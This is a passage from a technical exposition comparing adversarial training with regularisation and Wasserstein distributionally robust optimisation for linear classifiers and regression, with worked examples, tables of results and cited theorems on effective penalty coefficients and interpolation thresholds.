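Work on robust classification before 2008 mostly gave each example a separate disturbance budget. Xu and colleagues considered this too pessimistic, since it allows the worst disturbance to hit every example at once. Suppose the real disturbances add up to at most $c$, but could all fall on a single example. Separate budgets cover every case only if each of the $n$ examples has a budget of $c$, which allows a total disturbance of $nc$. Xu and colleagues use this to explain an earlier finding that ordinary regularised classifiers often outperform classifiers trained with separate budgets when the disturbance is neutral noise.

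They also use the shared budget to explain why regularisation helps on new data, by treating the test set as a perturbed copy of the training set. With enough data, nearly every test example can be paired with its own nearby training example of the same label, so turning one set into the other requires only a small perturbation for nearly every example. The penalty outside the loss limits how much these perturbations can raise the loss. If the total perturbation is uncertain, the right coefficient for the penalty is the expected total.

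These arguments don't apply to an attacker who alters inputs on purpose. An attacker who changes one image by less than the limit still can't change another by more than the limit. Separate budgets for each image therefore describe this attacker correctly, even though they are a pessimistic model of noise.

### Moving probability instead of examples

The argument for a shared budget relies on the hinge loss having a slope of exactly 1 below a margin of 1. The logistic loss has a smaller slope, which approaches 1 only at very negative margins. In the three-margin example, the total logistic loss is 1.699. Moving the first example is again the best use of a shared budget of 0.3, but it raises the total by only 0.197. An exact penalty outside the logistic loss needs a stronger attacker, who can split an example and move only part of it.

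Distributionally robust optimisation provides such an attacker. It treats the training set as a probability distribution, with probability $1/n$ on each example, and trains on the worst distribution within some distance of it. The distance is often a Wasserstein distance. In *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Kuhn, Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues (2019) explain it as the lowest cost of reshaping one pile of dirt into another. For the type-1 distance, moving a unit of probability costs as much as the distance it travels. A type-1 ball of radius $\varepsilon$ therefore contains every distribution that an attacker can produce by moving the probability an average distance of at most $\varepsilon$. (Several papers write $p$ for the type of the distance, which has nothing to do with the dual norm $\ell_p$.)

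Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015) worked out the logistic case in *Distributionally Robust Logistic Regression*. If the attacker can move inputs but cannot change labels, the worst average loss over the ball is exactly

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\log\big(1+e^{-m_i}\big)+\varepsilon\|w\|_p .$$

This is ordinary regularised logistic regression, with the ball's radius as the penalty strength. Measuring distances between inputs in the $\ell_\infty$ norm gives the lasso penalty. *Distributional Robustness and Regularization in Statistical Learning* (Gao, Chen and Kleywegt, 2017) gives a short proof that also covers the hinge loss and doesn't require convexity. Both results also hold for separable data.

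### Why a little probability goes a long way

We can use the shared budget of 0.3 again to see how the attacker increases the logistic loss by the full penalty. An attacker who moves only a fraction $t$ of one example can move it a distance of $0.3/t$. The table shows how much the total logistic loss increases when the attacker does this to the first or third example.

| Fraction moved | Distance | Increase from the example with margin −0.5 | Increase from the example with margin 2.0 |
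|---|---|---|---|
| all | 0.3 | 0.1970 | 0.0409 |
| 1/10 | 3 | 0.2556 | 0.1186 |
| 1/100 | 30 | 0.2953 | 0.2787 |
| 1/1000 | 300 | 0.2995 | 0.2979 |

Both columns approach 0.3. The two examples differ a great deal at first because the loss is much flatter at a margin of 2.0 than at −0.5. But when the attack lowers the margin by 300, the loss has a slope of magnitude close to 1 over nearly all of that distance, so the starting margin hardly affects the increase. In the limit, the increase depends only on the budget and $\|w\|_p$, so the penalty no longer involves the margins and can stand outside the loss.

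The proof by Gao and colleagues has the same structure. The slope of the loss is at most 1 in absolute value, so the attacker cannot gain more than $\varepsilon\|w\|_p$, but they can get arbitrarily close to this bound by moving a shrinking amount of probability further and further away. The proof also shows why separability stops mattering. The hinge loss is flat above a margin of 1, but when a small amount of probability moves far enough, crossing the flat part uses only a negligible share of $\varepsilon$.

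With the logistic loss and nonzero weights, the attacker can approach the full penalty but never reach it. With the hinge loss, an attacker who moves the whole first example by 0.3 gets the full increase of 0.3. Kuhn and colleagues' statement that the full penalty is never reached for convex losses in general when inputs are unbounded is therefore too strong.

The argument also fails if inputs have a limited range. Kuhn and colleagues give an example with a single data point at 0 and a loss of $\max(0,\,\xi-1)$ at position $\xi$. If the attacker can move probability anywhere, the worst loss is $\varepsilon$, the same as the outside penalty. If positions above 2 are impossible, the attacker does best by moving a fraction $\varepsilon/2$ of the probability to 2, and the worst loss is only $\varepsilon/2$ (for $\varepsilon<2$). Pixel values also have a fixed range, so for images the outside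 penalty is only an upper bound on the loss a type-1 attacker can add.

### What if the labels are uncertain?

Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues also let the attacker change labels, which uses $\kappa$ of the attacker's budget per unit of probability. Flipping the label of an example with margin $m$ changes its logistic loss from $\log(1+e^{-m})$ to $\log(1+e^{m})$, an increase of exactly $m$. The attacker therefore gains most by flipping the labels of the examples that the classifier gets right most confidently.

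In the three-margin example, suppose $\kappa=1$ and the shared budget is still 0.3. The attacker can flip the label on 30% of the third example, which raises the total loss by $0.3\times2.0=0.6$. Moving inputs would raise it by at most 0.3. The worst-case loss now includes an extra term that depends on the margins, so the penalty is no longer just a multiple of the weight norm. As $\kappa$ grows, flipping labels stops being worthwhile and the extra term disappears. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues think certainty about the labels is unrealistic in most applications and that a finite $\kappa$ may be more satisfying.

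### Adversarial training as a Wasserstein problem

Separate budgets also have a distributional version. A type-$s$ Wasserstein distance averages the distance moved raised to the power $s$, then takes the $s$-th root. As $s$ grows, long moves count for more, and the type-$\infty$ distance is the furthest that any of the probability has to move. An attacker confined to a type-$\infty$ ball of radius $\varepsilon$ can still split an example into fragments, but can't move any fragment further than $\varepsilon$.

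Khim and Loh (2019) prove in *Adversarial risk bounds via function transformation* that this attacker is equivalent to the one in adversarial training. Moving every example to its worst allowed position produces a distribution inside the ball, so this attacker can do at least as much damage. It can also split an example into fragments and move them separately, but each fragment moves at most $\varepsilon$ and so does no more damage than the worst perturbation of the original example. The result also holds for nonlinear classifiers, provided the loss is continuous or takes only finitely many values.

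If no probability mass moves further than $\varepsilon$, the average movement is at most $\varepsilon$. The type-$\infty$ ball therefore lies inside the type-1 ball of the same radius, so the loss with the penalty inside is never larger than the loss with the penalty added outside. In the three-margin example, a radius of 0.3 gives a total hinge loss of 2.9 for type $\infty$ and 3.2 for type 1.

For the hinge loss, Khim and Loh also give a bound that makes the two penalties easy to compare:

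$$\frac1n\sum_i\max\big(0,1-m_i+\varepsilon\|w\|_p\big)\;\le\;\frac1n\sum_i\max(0,1-m_i)+\varepsilon\|w\|_p\cdot a ,$$

where $a$ is the share of examples whose hinge loss is positive after the attack. In the example, $a$ is 2/3 and the bound is exact. Replacing $a$ with 1 gives the outside penalty of the type-1 ball. Khim and Loh point out that this is a loose bound when a good robust classifier exists, because $a$ is then small. The effect on training can be large.

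Types between 1 and $\infty$ usually have no such simple formula, but Gao and colleagues derive an approximation for small radii and smooth losses. For a linear classifier, it is $\varepsilon\|w\|_p$ times a kind of average of the slopes of the loss at the training examples. The slopes of the logistic loss at the three margins have absolute values of 0.62, 0.45 and 0.12. The factor is their ordinary average, 0.40, for type $\infty$ and their root mean square, 0.45, for type 2. The exact factor for type 1 is 1, because the attacker can move probability to where the loss is steepest. For nonlinear models, the same approximation leads to penalties on the gradient of the loss.

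### Using both budgets at once

A model may need to guard against both attacks and an unrepresentative training set, which are different tasks. Selvi, Kreačić and colleagues (2024) combine the two in *Distributionally and Adversarially Robust Logistic Regression via Intersecting Wasserstein Balls*. They do so because adversarially trained models overfit badly, often worse than ordinarily trained ones.

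Selvi and colleagues argue against fixing this with a larger attack radius, because the type-$\infty$ radius that would account for sampling error is typically too large to be useful. A single remote region missing from the training set can make the type-$\infty$ distance large, however unlikely that region is, whereas the type-1 distance counts the region only in proportion to its probability.

They therefore give the attacker a separate budget $\varepsilon$ for each example and then let the distribution shift by an average distance of up to $\rho$. If labels are certain and both budgets use the same norm, Gao and colleagues' argument gives the worst-case loss directly, since the logistic loss of the robust margin still has a slope of at most 1:

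$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\log\big(1+e^{-m_i+\varepsilon\|w\|_p}\big)+\rho\,\|w\|_p .$$

The same norm now appears both inside and outside the loss.

The radius $\rho$ is hard to choose. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues give a radius that guarantees, with a chosen level of confidence, that the ball contains the distribution the data came from. For large datasets, this radius shrinks only in proportion to $n^{-1/d}$. With 10 features, halving it takes 1,024 times as much data. Selvi and colleagues choose the radius by cross-validation instead. They also shrink the set of distributions by keeping only those close to a second dataset, which may be synthetic or come from a related source. This makes the exact problem NP-hard, so they solve a convex approximation.

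### Rows and columns in regression

Linear regression has a similar pair of results. Put the training inputs in a matrix $X$, with one row per example and one column per feature, and let the attacker add a disturbance matrix $\Delta$. Robust regression chooses the weights that minimise

$$\max_{\Delta}\ \|y-(X+\Delta)w\|_2 .$$

Ribeiro and colleagues compare two limits on $\Delta$. One caps the $\ell_q$ norm of each row at $\varepsilon$, so every example has its own budget. The objective is then $\sqrt{\sum_i(|r_i|+\varepsilon\|w\|_p)^2}$, where $r_i$ is the residual of example $i$. Minimising this gives the same weights as adversarial training with squared error.

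If instead each column has an $\ell_2$ norm of at most $c$, every feature has a budget, which all the examples share. The vector $\Delta w$ is a sum of the columns, each multiplied by its weight, so its length is at most $c\|w\|_1$. To reach this length, the attacker lines up every column with the vector of residuals, choosing the signs so that all the changes add up. The objective becomes

$$\|y-Xw\|_2+c\,\|w\|_1 .$$

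This is the square-root lasso, which adds an $\ell_1$ penalty to the root-mean-square error. Dividing by $\sqrt n$ to get the root-mean-square error turns the coefficient $c$ into $c/\sqrt n$. Ribeiro and colleagues leave out the factor of $1/\sqrt n$ when they state the result.

The two methods share a practical advantage over the ordinary lasso. The standard theory recommends a lasso penalty strength that doubles when the noise doubles, so setting it requires knowing how noisy the data are. In Ribeiro and colleagues' error bound for $\ell_\infty$ adversarial training, the required radius stays the same when the noise is rescaled.

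Suppose there are two training examples, the weights satisfy $\|w\|_1=1$, and the row attacker can change each feature of each example by up to 0.5. The smallest column budget that allows all of these changes is $0.5\sqrt2\approx0.707$. If the residuals are 3 and 4, the residual vector has length 5. The row attacker raises it to 5.701 and the column attacker to 5.707. If the residuals are 0 and 5, the length is again 5, and the column attacker again raises it to 5.707, by changing only the second example. The row attacker reaches only 5.523, because they cannot transfer the first example's budget to the second.

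## What difference does it make that the penalty is inside?

An outside penalty pulls the weights towards zero with a strength that the practitioner fixes in advance. The pull of an inside penalty depends on the training examples and changes as the model learns. An example classified correctly by a wide margin adds almost nothing to the pull, while a misclassified example adds a lot. In linear regression, an inside penalty also lets adversarial training fit the data exactly at radii well above zero, which lasso and ridge can't do at any positive penalty strength, and it makes the choice of a good radius independent of how noisy the data are.

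### The effective coefficient

Let $\tilde m_i = m_i-\varepsilon\|w\|_p$ be the robust margin of example $i$. Wherever the loss and the norm are differentiable, the gradient of the adversarial objective is

$$-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n|\ell'(\tilde m_i)|\,y_i x_i\;+\;\varepsilon\Big(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n|\ell'(\tilde m_i)|\Big)\nabla\|w\|_p .$$

In gradient descent, the first term of this gradient improves the fit and the second shrinks the norm. An outside penalty $\lambda\|w\|_p$ would contribute $\lambda\nabla\|w\|_p$ to the gradient, so the inside penalty has an effective coefficient of $\varepsilon$ times the average steepness of the loss at the robust margins.

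For the logistic loss, the steepness is $1/(1+e^{\tilde m})$. If $\varepsilon\|w\|_p=0.5$, an example with a margin of 5 contributes a factor of 0.011 to the average, and one with a margin of −1 contributes 0.818, which is 74 times as much.

| Margin | Robust margin | Logistic, no attack | Logistic, attacked | Hinge, attacked | Exponential, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.5 | 0.007 | 0.011 | 0 | 0.011 |
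| 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.231 | 0.332 | 1 | 0.497 |
| −1 | −1.5 | 0.731 | 0.818 | 1 | 4.482 |

If these three examples were the whole training set, the effective coefficient would be $0.387\,\varepsilon$ for the logistic loss and $0.667\,\varepsilon$ for the hinge loss. Neither loss is ever steeper than 1, so the coefficient can't exceed $\varepsilon$. The exponential loss has no such limit, and a few badly misclassified examples can push its coefficient far above $\varepsilon$.

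The attack also changes how much each example counts in the first term of the gradient. In ordinary logistic training, the example with margin −1 has 109 times the influence of the example with margin 5. Under attack, the ratio falls to 74, so confidently classified examples gain influence relative to misclassified ones. With the hinge loss, the example with margin 1.2 has no influence in ordinary training and full influence under attack.

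Because of this reweighting, no single outside coefficient reproduces adversarial training in general. Even if $\lambda$ matches the effective coefficient at the adversarial solution, the clean loss weights the examples differently there, so its minimum usually lies elsewhere. The exponential loss is an exception. Subtracting $\varepsilon\|w\|_p$ from every margin multiplies every loss by $e^{\varepsilon\|w\|_p}$, which leaves the relative weights alone. Taking logarithms turns the adversarial objective into

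$$\log\Big(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n e^{-m_i}\Big)+\varepsilon\|w\|_p ,$$

with the penalty outside the logarithm of the clean loss. If the solution is finite, an outside penalty on the clean loss itself gives the same weights when $\lambda$ equals $\varepsilon$ times the average clean loss at that solution. That number isn't known before training, and it changes with the data and the radius.

### Small weights and large weights

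When the weights are close to zero, so are all the margins, and every example has about the same steepness. The inside penalty then acts like an outside one, with coefficient $\varepsilon/2$ for the logistic loss and $\varepsilon$ for the hinge loss. For the hinge loss, the match is exact as long as every margin is at most 1:

$$\frac1n\sum_i\max(0,1-\tilde m_i)=\frac1n\sum_i\max(0,1-m_i)+\varepsilon\|w\|_p .$$

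This regime determines whether the optimal weights are zero. Let $\bar z$ be the average of $y_ix_i$ over the training set. A small step from zero to $w$ changes the objective by about $|\ell'(0)|\,(\varepsilon\|w\|_p-w\cdot\bar z)$. Since $w\cdot\bar z$ can be as large as $\|w\|_p\|\bar z\|_q$, some small step lowers the objective if $\varepsilon<\|\bar z\|_q$. If $\varepsilon\ge\|\bar z\|_q$, no step does, and because the objective is convex, zero weights are optimal overall (for a classifier without an intercept).

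At the other extreme, the data are robustly separable and the loss can approach zero. If some $w$ gives every example a positive robust margin, doubling $w$ doubles both $m_i$ and $\varepsilon\|w\|_p$, and therefore every robust margin. The earlier example had weights $(3,-4)$, input $(1, 0.5)$, label $+1$ and an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 0.1. The table compares the adversarial loss with an outside penalty of the same nominal strength as these weights are scaled up.

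| Weights | Robust margin | Adversarial logistic loss | Effective coefficient | Clean loss plus $0.1\|w\|_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(3,-4)$ | 0.3 | 0.554 | 0.0426 | 1.013 |
| $(30,-40)$ | 3 | 0.049 | 0.0047 | 7.000 |
| $(60,-80)$ | 6 | 0.002 | 0.0002 | 14.000 |

With the penalty inside the loss, larger weights always help, so they keep growing during training, in a direction that depends on the attack norm. The hinge loss reaches zero once the smallest robust margin is 1, and the penalty then disappears. A penalty outside the loss keeps the weights finite. With a coefficient of 0.1, the best multiple of $(3,-4)$ is zero, and with 0.01 it is about 2.6.

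The attack still matters as the coefficient fades. Both terms of the gradient contain the same steepness factors, so the penalty and the pull of the data fade together. An outside penalty stays constant while the pull of the data fades, and the weights stop growing where the two balance.

If every nonzero weight vector leaves some robust margin negative, scaling the weights up eventually raises the loss, so the adversarial optimum is finite too. Some datasets skip this middle case between unbounded weights and zero weights. In Feng and Paudice's two-point dataset, $\bar z=(0.5,\,0.375)$ has an $\ell_\infty$ norm of 0.5, which is also the radius at which the data stop being robustly separable. The weights grow without limit below that radius, and zero weights are optimal at or above it.

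### Why weight decay is the more pessimistic penalty

Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out in 2014 that the penalty fades when the margins are good. They described $\ell_1$ weight decay as more "worst case" than adversarial training because weight decay stays active even then. They also warned that the penalty may not fade if the model is too simple to fit the data. Such a model keeps many small or negative margins, so the penalty stays strong and makes the underfitting worse.

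With more than two classes, weight decay overestimates the effect of an attack even more. A multiclass linear classifier has one weight vector per class, and $\ell_1$ weight decay penalises each of them as if the attacker could perturb the classes' scores independently. Suppose two wrong classes have weights $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$ and the right class has zero weights. An $\ell_\infty$ attacker can raise either wrong score by $2\varepsilon$, but doing so leaves the other unchanged. The penalty counts both increases even though the attacker can't achieve them together. The exact formula for two classes doesn't carry over either. Ribeiro and colleagues note in their 2024 paper on solvers that their theorem fails for multinomial logistic regression.

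Goodfellow and colleagues also compared the two penalties on maxout networks, neural networks in which each hidden unit outputs the largest of several linear functions. Adversarial training on handwritten digits with an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 0.25 worked well, and in one comparison it reduced the error on unaltered test digits from 0.94% to 0.84%. Applying $\ell_1$ weight decay to the first layer with a coefficient of 0.0025 left the network stuck at over 5% error on the training set. Smaller coefficients let the network train but gave no regularisation benefit.

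The two coefficients differ by a factor of 100, but they aren't directly comparable because one limits the change to each pixel and the other multiplies a sum of absolute weights. The training objective also gave half its weight to clean examples. For a linear classifier trained this way, an average steepness of 0.01 on the attacked examples would give an effective coefficient of $0.5\times0.25\times0.01=0.00125$, which is below 0.0025. The result is what we would expect from fading, but the experiment doesn't separate fading from the other differences between a deep network and a linear model.

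### Regression: a kink at zero residual

Squared error never flattens out, so in regression the penalty works differently. As before, $r_i$ is the residual of example $i$, and the worst-case squared error expands to

$$\big(|r_i|+\varepsilon\|w\|_p\big)^2=r_i^2+2\varepsilon\|w\|_p\,|r_i|+\varepsilon^2\|w\|_p^2 .$$

The effective coefficient on $\|w\|_p$ is now $2\varepsilon\big(\tfrac1n\sum_i|r_i|+\varepsilon\|w\|_p\big)$. It falls as the fit improves, but only to $2\varepsilon^2\|w\|_p$.

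The middle term has a kink where the residual is zero. In ordinary least squares, an example's pull on the weights shrinks to zero as its residual does. Here, a pull proportional to $\varepsilon\|w\|_p$ remains until the residual is exactly zero. The kink can therefore set residuals to exactly zero, just as the kink in the lasso penalty sets some weights to exactly zero.

Ribeiro and colleagues illustrate this with a single training example whose response is 1 and whose input has length 1, under an $\ell_2$ attack of radius $\varepsilon$. The best weights are a multiple $c$ of the input, and the square root of the objective is $|1-c|+\varepsilon|c|$. Between $c=0$ and $c=1$ this is a straight line with slope $\varepsilon-1$, so the minimum is at $c=1$, a perfect fit, when $\varepsilon<1$ and at $c=0$ when $\varepsilon>1$. The table compares this with ridge and lasso, with the penalty strength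 $\lambda$ set equal to $\varepsilon$ and a single feature so that all the norms agree.

| $\varepsilon$ or $\lambda$ | Adversarial training | Ridge | Lasso |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |

### When does training fit the data exactly?

With more features than examples, many weight vectors usually fit the training data perfectly. The one with the smallest norm is the minimum-norm interpolator. Ribeiro, Zachariah and Schön (2022), in *Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression*, proved that adversarial training returns it for all sufficiently small radii, with the dual norm as the norm. The 2023 paper by Ribeiro and colleagues gives the exact threshold. Let $X$ be the matrix of inputs, with linearly independent rows, and let $\alpha$ be the vector that maximises $\alpha\cdot y$ subject to $\|X^\top\alpha\|_q\le1$.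 The minimum-dual-norm interpolator is a solution for positive radii exactly when

$$\varepsilon\;\le\;\frac{1}{n\,\max_i|\alpha_i|}.$$

The number $|\alpha_i|$ is the rate at which the smallest possible norm changes as the response $y_i$ changes. Suppose the model misses $y_i$ by a small amount $t$, in the direction that allows a smaller norm. The kink term adds $2\varepsilon\|w\|_p\,t/n$ to the objective, while the norm falls by $|\alpha_i|t$, which lowers the objective by about $2\varepsilon^2\|w\|_p|\alpha_i|t$. The miss therefore lowers the objective overall only if $\varepsilon|\alpha_i|>1/n$, so a perfect fit remains optimal until the radius $\varepsilon$ exceeds $1/(n|\alpha_i|)$ for the example with the largest $|\alpha_i|$. Under lasso or ridge, the miss adds only $t^2/n$ while the reduction from the smaller norm is proportional to $t$, so a small enough miss always lowers the objective.

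For large radii, the solution is zero. This happens exactly when

$$\varepsilon\;\ge\;\frac{\|X^\top y\|_q}{\|y\|_1}.$$

If the responses are labels of $+1$ and $-1$, then $\|y\|_1=n$ and this is the classification threshold $\|\bar z\|_q$ from above. Lasso also sets the weights to zero at a finite penalty, but ridge only shrinks them towards zero.

Suppose the inputs $(1,0,0)$ and $(0,2,1)$ both have response 1, and the attack is $\ell_\infty$. The interpolator with the smallest $\ell_1$ norm is $(1,0.5,0)$. Raising the first response by $t$ raises this smallest norm by $t$, and raising the second by $t$ raises it by $t/2$, so $\alpha=(1,0.5)$ and the threshold is $1/(2\times1)=0.5$. The vector $X^\top y$ is $(1,2,1)$, so the solution is zero when the radius is at least $2/2=1$. Training compromises between fit and norm only when the radius is between 0.5 and 1.

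Ribeiro and colleagues tested the threshold on synthetic data with 60 examples and 200 independent Gaussian features. As they reduced the radius, the training error dropped abruptly to zero at the predicted threshold. With ridge and lasso, the error approached zero gradually as the penalty shrank. The abrupt drop also appeared in four other settings, including one with the wheat genomes. In the Gaussian setting, the threshold rose as they added features and kept the number of examples at 60.

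When the radius is below the threshold, adversarial training fits the training data perfectly, including the noise, so the only protection against overfitting is the interpolator's small norm. On the wheat data with 1,000 features, well-tuned $\ell_\infty$ adversarial training and lasso both predicted much better than the minimum-$\ell_1$-norm interpolator. This advantage shrank as the number of features grew.

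Stefansson, Vävinggren and Ribeiro (2026), in *Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training*, extended both thresholds to a whole family of methods. They let the attacker move the training distribution within a Wasserstein ball of type $s$, for $s$ from 2 to $\infty$. (With squared error and a type below 2, the worst-case loss is infinite.) For every such type, they showed that the worst-case loss is

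$$\max_{t}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big(|r_i|+t_i\|w\|_p\big)^2,\qquad t_i\ge0,\quad \Big(\frac1n\sum_i t_i^s\Big)^{1/s}\le\varepsilon ,$$

with the constraint becoming $t_i\le\varepsilon$ for type $\infty$. The attacker chooses a separate radius $t_i$ for each example, subject to a shared limit. Type $\infty$ is adversarial training, and type 2 under the $\ell_\infty$ norm gives the square of the square-root lasso's objective.

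The interpolation threshold is the same for every type above 2, except that when several vectors $\alpha$ solve the maximisation, the threshold uses the one whose largest entry is smallest. For type 2, the threshold is $1/(\sqrt n\,\|\alpha\|_2)$, with the smallest $\|\alpha\|_2$ among the solutions. This is never lower and usually higher, so the square-root lasso keeps fitting the data exactly at larger radii. In the two-example problem, its threshold is 0.63 instead of 0.5. The thresholds differ because missing a single response by $t$ raises the root-mean-square error by $t/\sqrt n$, but raises the average absolute residual, which determines the increase in the adversarial training objective, by only $t/n$.

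### How close are lasso and ridge?

Away from these extremes, the solutions can be nearly indistinguishable. Ribeiro and colleagues compared lasso with $\ell_\infty$ adversarial training on data from 442 diabetes patients, with 10 variables such as age, body mass index and blood pressure, and a measure of disease progression as the response. They varied lasso's penalty strength and the attack radius, and plotted the weights against their $\ell_1$ norm. The curves for the two methods almost coincided, and both methods set some weights to exactly zero.

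A short calculation accounts for part of this. Suppose the responses are positive, each feature averages zero over the training set, and no prediction is larger in absolute value than its response. Then no residual is negative, and the average absolute residual is just the average response $\bar y$, because the predictions average zero. The adversarial objective becomes

$$\frac1n\sum_i r_i^2+2\varepsilon\,\bar y\,\|w\|_p+\varepsilon^2\|w\|_p^2 .$$

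The penalty now depends only on $\|w\|_p$, not on the residuals. Each solution for an $\ell_\infty$ attack is therefore also a lasso solution for some $\lambda$, and each solution for an $\ell_2$ attack is a ridge solution. On the diabetes data, the curves stayed close even where the condition on the predictions failed. Ribeiro and colleagues attribute this to features whose distribution is symmetric around zero. The extra gradient term from the kink is proportional to the sum of the inputs, each multiplied by the sign of its residual, and with many examples these products roughly cancel.

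Ridge regularization and $\ell_2$ adversarial training have matching sets of solutions, but their weights shrink at different rates as the penalty or attack radius grows. In the 2022 comparison by Ribeiro and colleagues, the ridge weights decayed slowly, while the adversarial weights all dropped to zero at a radius of about 0.3.

Sabelli (2026), in *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions*, tracked how the penalty changes during training. The analysis covers stochastic gradient descent with many features and a fresh Gaussian example at each step. With squared error and an $\ell_2$ attack, the risk evolves, up to constant factors, as it would in ordinary least squares with a learning rate and a ridge penalty that both adapt during training. If training converges, the final weights solve a ridge problem whose coefficient is the final value of the adaptive penalty.

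The quantity that governs these changes is the ratio $\kappa$ of the weight norm to the root-mean-square residual. For Gaussian residuals, the average absolute residual is $c=\sqrt{2/\pi}\approx0.80$ times the root-mean-square residual. Differentiating the expanded square and comparing the pull towards zero with the pull of the data gives a ridge coefficient of

$$\frac{\varepsilon^2+c\,\varepsilon/\kappa}{1+c\,\varepsilon\,\kappa}.$$

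At a radius of 0.5, this is 4.1 when $\kappa=0.1$, 0.46 when $\kappa=1$ and 0.06 when $\kappa=10$. The penalty shrinks as the model's fit improves. A ridge penalty can therefore reproduce the end point of adversarial training, but only with a coefficient that depends on where training ends.

With noiseless responses, the coefficient can fall to zero. For standard normal inputs, the adversarial optimum is then exactly the true weight vector at every $\ell_2$ radius up to $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, whereas any positive ridge penalty shrinks it. However, the kink makes optimisation harder. Sabelli shows that no constant learning rate guarantees steady progress towards the minimum, whereas some do in noiseless ordinary least squares. Close to the minimum, each example still contributes a gradient that doesn't shrink with its residual.

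### Choosing the radius without knowing the noise

The adaptive coefficient also explains why a good $\ell_\infty$ radius doesn't depend on the noise level. Suppose $y=Xw^*+u$, where $w^*$ is the true weight vector and $u$ is noise. The usual guarantee for lasso requires a penalty strong enough to outweigh the chance correlation between the features and the noise. Ribeiro and colleagues set it beside their own guarantee for adversarial training:

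$$\text{lasso: } \lambda>\frac{3\,\|X^\top u\|_\infty}{n},\qquad\text{adversarial training: } \varepsilon>\frac{3\,\|X^\top u\|_\infty}{\|u\|_1}.$$

The scale of the noise cancels out of the required radius but not the required $\lambda$. The effective coefficient restores it, because that coefficient is the radius multiplied by the average absolute residual. Near a good solution the residuals are close to the noise, so this average is about $\|u\|_1/n$, and multiplying the required radius by $\|u\|_1/n$ gives exactly the required $\lambda$. In effect, the penalty in adversarial training scales automatically with an estimate of the noise level based on the residuals.

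For Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ and inputs with entries of at most $M$, the suitable values are

$$\lambda\propto M\sigma\sqrt{\frac{\log d}{n}},\qquad \varepsilon\propto M\sqrt{\frac{\log d}{n}} .$$

With enough data, both methods have errors of the same order, $M\sigma\sqrt{(\log d)/n}$, where the error is the average squared difference between the predictions and the noiseless responses on the training inputs. The radius still depends on the scale of the inputs, the number of features and the number of examples.

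It must also exceed the interpolation threshold once the dataset is large enough. Otherwise the guarantee would apply to an interpolator, whose predictions reproduce all the noise and so have an average error of about $\sigma^2$, however large $n$ is. That would contradict the guarantee, under which the error shrinks towards zero.

Stefansson and colleagues show that the same noise-free choice of radius works for every Wasserstein type from 2 to $\infty$. Under the $\ell_\infty$ norm, if few of the true weights are nonzero and the features are not too strongly correlated, the error shrinks like $1/n$ instead of $1/\sqrt n$. In their simulations, the errors shrank at the predicted rates for types 2, 3, 6 and $\infty$. They suggest that future work look for cases where the type makes a significant difference.

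### How well does a default radius work?

The required radius depends on the noise only through a ratio that is unaffected by the noise's scale, so simulated noise can replace the real noise when computing it. Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) draw many standard normal vectors $u$, compute $\|X^\top u\|_\infty/\|u\|_1$ for each, and use the 95th percentile as the default radius. If the responses were pure Gaussian noise, training at this radius would return zero weights about 95% of the time. They omit the theorem's factor of 3 because it was too conservative in practice.

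They compared this default with lasso and ridge on seven regression datasets. They chose the lasso and ridge penalties by cross-validation, which tries many values and keeps the one that predicts held-out data best. The table gives $R^2$, the share of the variation in the test responses that the model explains.

| Dataset | $\ell_\infty$ attack, default radius | Lasso, cross-validated | $\ell_2$ attack, default radius | Ridge, cross-validated |
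|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Diabetes | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Diamonds | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| House sales | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Pollution | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| US crime | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Wine | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.29 |

The default radius never beat cross-validation, but its $R^2$ was never more than 0.05 lower. Lasso with scikit-learn's default penalty had an $R^2$ of zero or slightly below on all seven datasets. That penalty coefficient is fixed regardless of the data, whereas the default radius is computed from the inputs. Ridge with its default penalty did about as well as cross-validated ridge on every dataset except the pollution data, where its $R^2$ was 0.61. The advantage of the default radius over an untuned outside penalty is therefore much clearer for lasso than for ridge.

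On the wheat data, with about 55,000 genetic features, the default radius gave an $R^2$ of 0.35 and cross-validated lasso gave 0.38. The interquartile ranges, 0.27 to 0.46 and 0.27 to 0.41, overlap almost entirely. Ribeiro and colleagues also tried the default radius on six classification datasets, although most of its justification applies only to regression. The results were mostly comparable with those of logistic regression with a default ridge penalty, and clearly better on a classification version of the wheat data.

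Their regression solver, which repeats a weighted ridge regression, makes both kinks visible. For an $\ell_\infty$ attack, each round gives example $i$ the weight

$$\frac{|r_i|+\varepsilon\|w\|_1}{|r_i|}$$

and gives feature $j$ a ridge penalty proportional to $1/|w_j|$. (The printed formula for the example weights omits $\varepsilon$.) As a residual approaches zero, its example's weight grows without limit, which holds the residual there. As a feature's weight approaches zero, its penalty does the same. The first effect produces exact fits and the second produces sparse weights.

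The solver's speed matters most when there are many features. With 30 features, it took 0.07 seconds, the same as the general-purpose package CVXPY with its default settings. With 30,000 features, it took 42 seconds, while CVXPY took 165 seconds, or 100 with the commercial solver MOSEK.

*Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features* (2025) extends the idea to kernel regression, with an attacker who perturbs the kernel's features instead of the original inputs. With its default radius, the method often performed about as well as kernel ridge regression with a cross-validated penalty.

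## Which weights does each attack norm favour?

On robustly separable data, the attack norm affects the direction in which the weights grow. With gradient descent, $\ell_\infty$ attacks push small weights towards zero, $\ell_1$ attacks pull the largest weights down until several are equal, and $\ell_2$ attacks give the same direction as training without attacks. A dataset with two examples can show all three effects.

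### One dataset and three attackers

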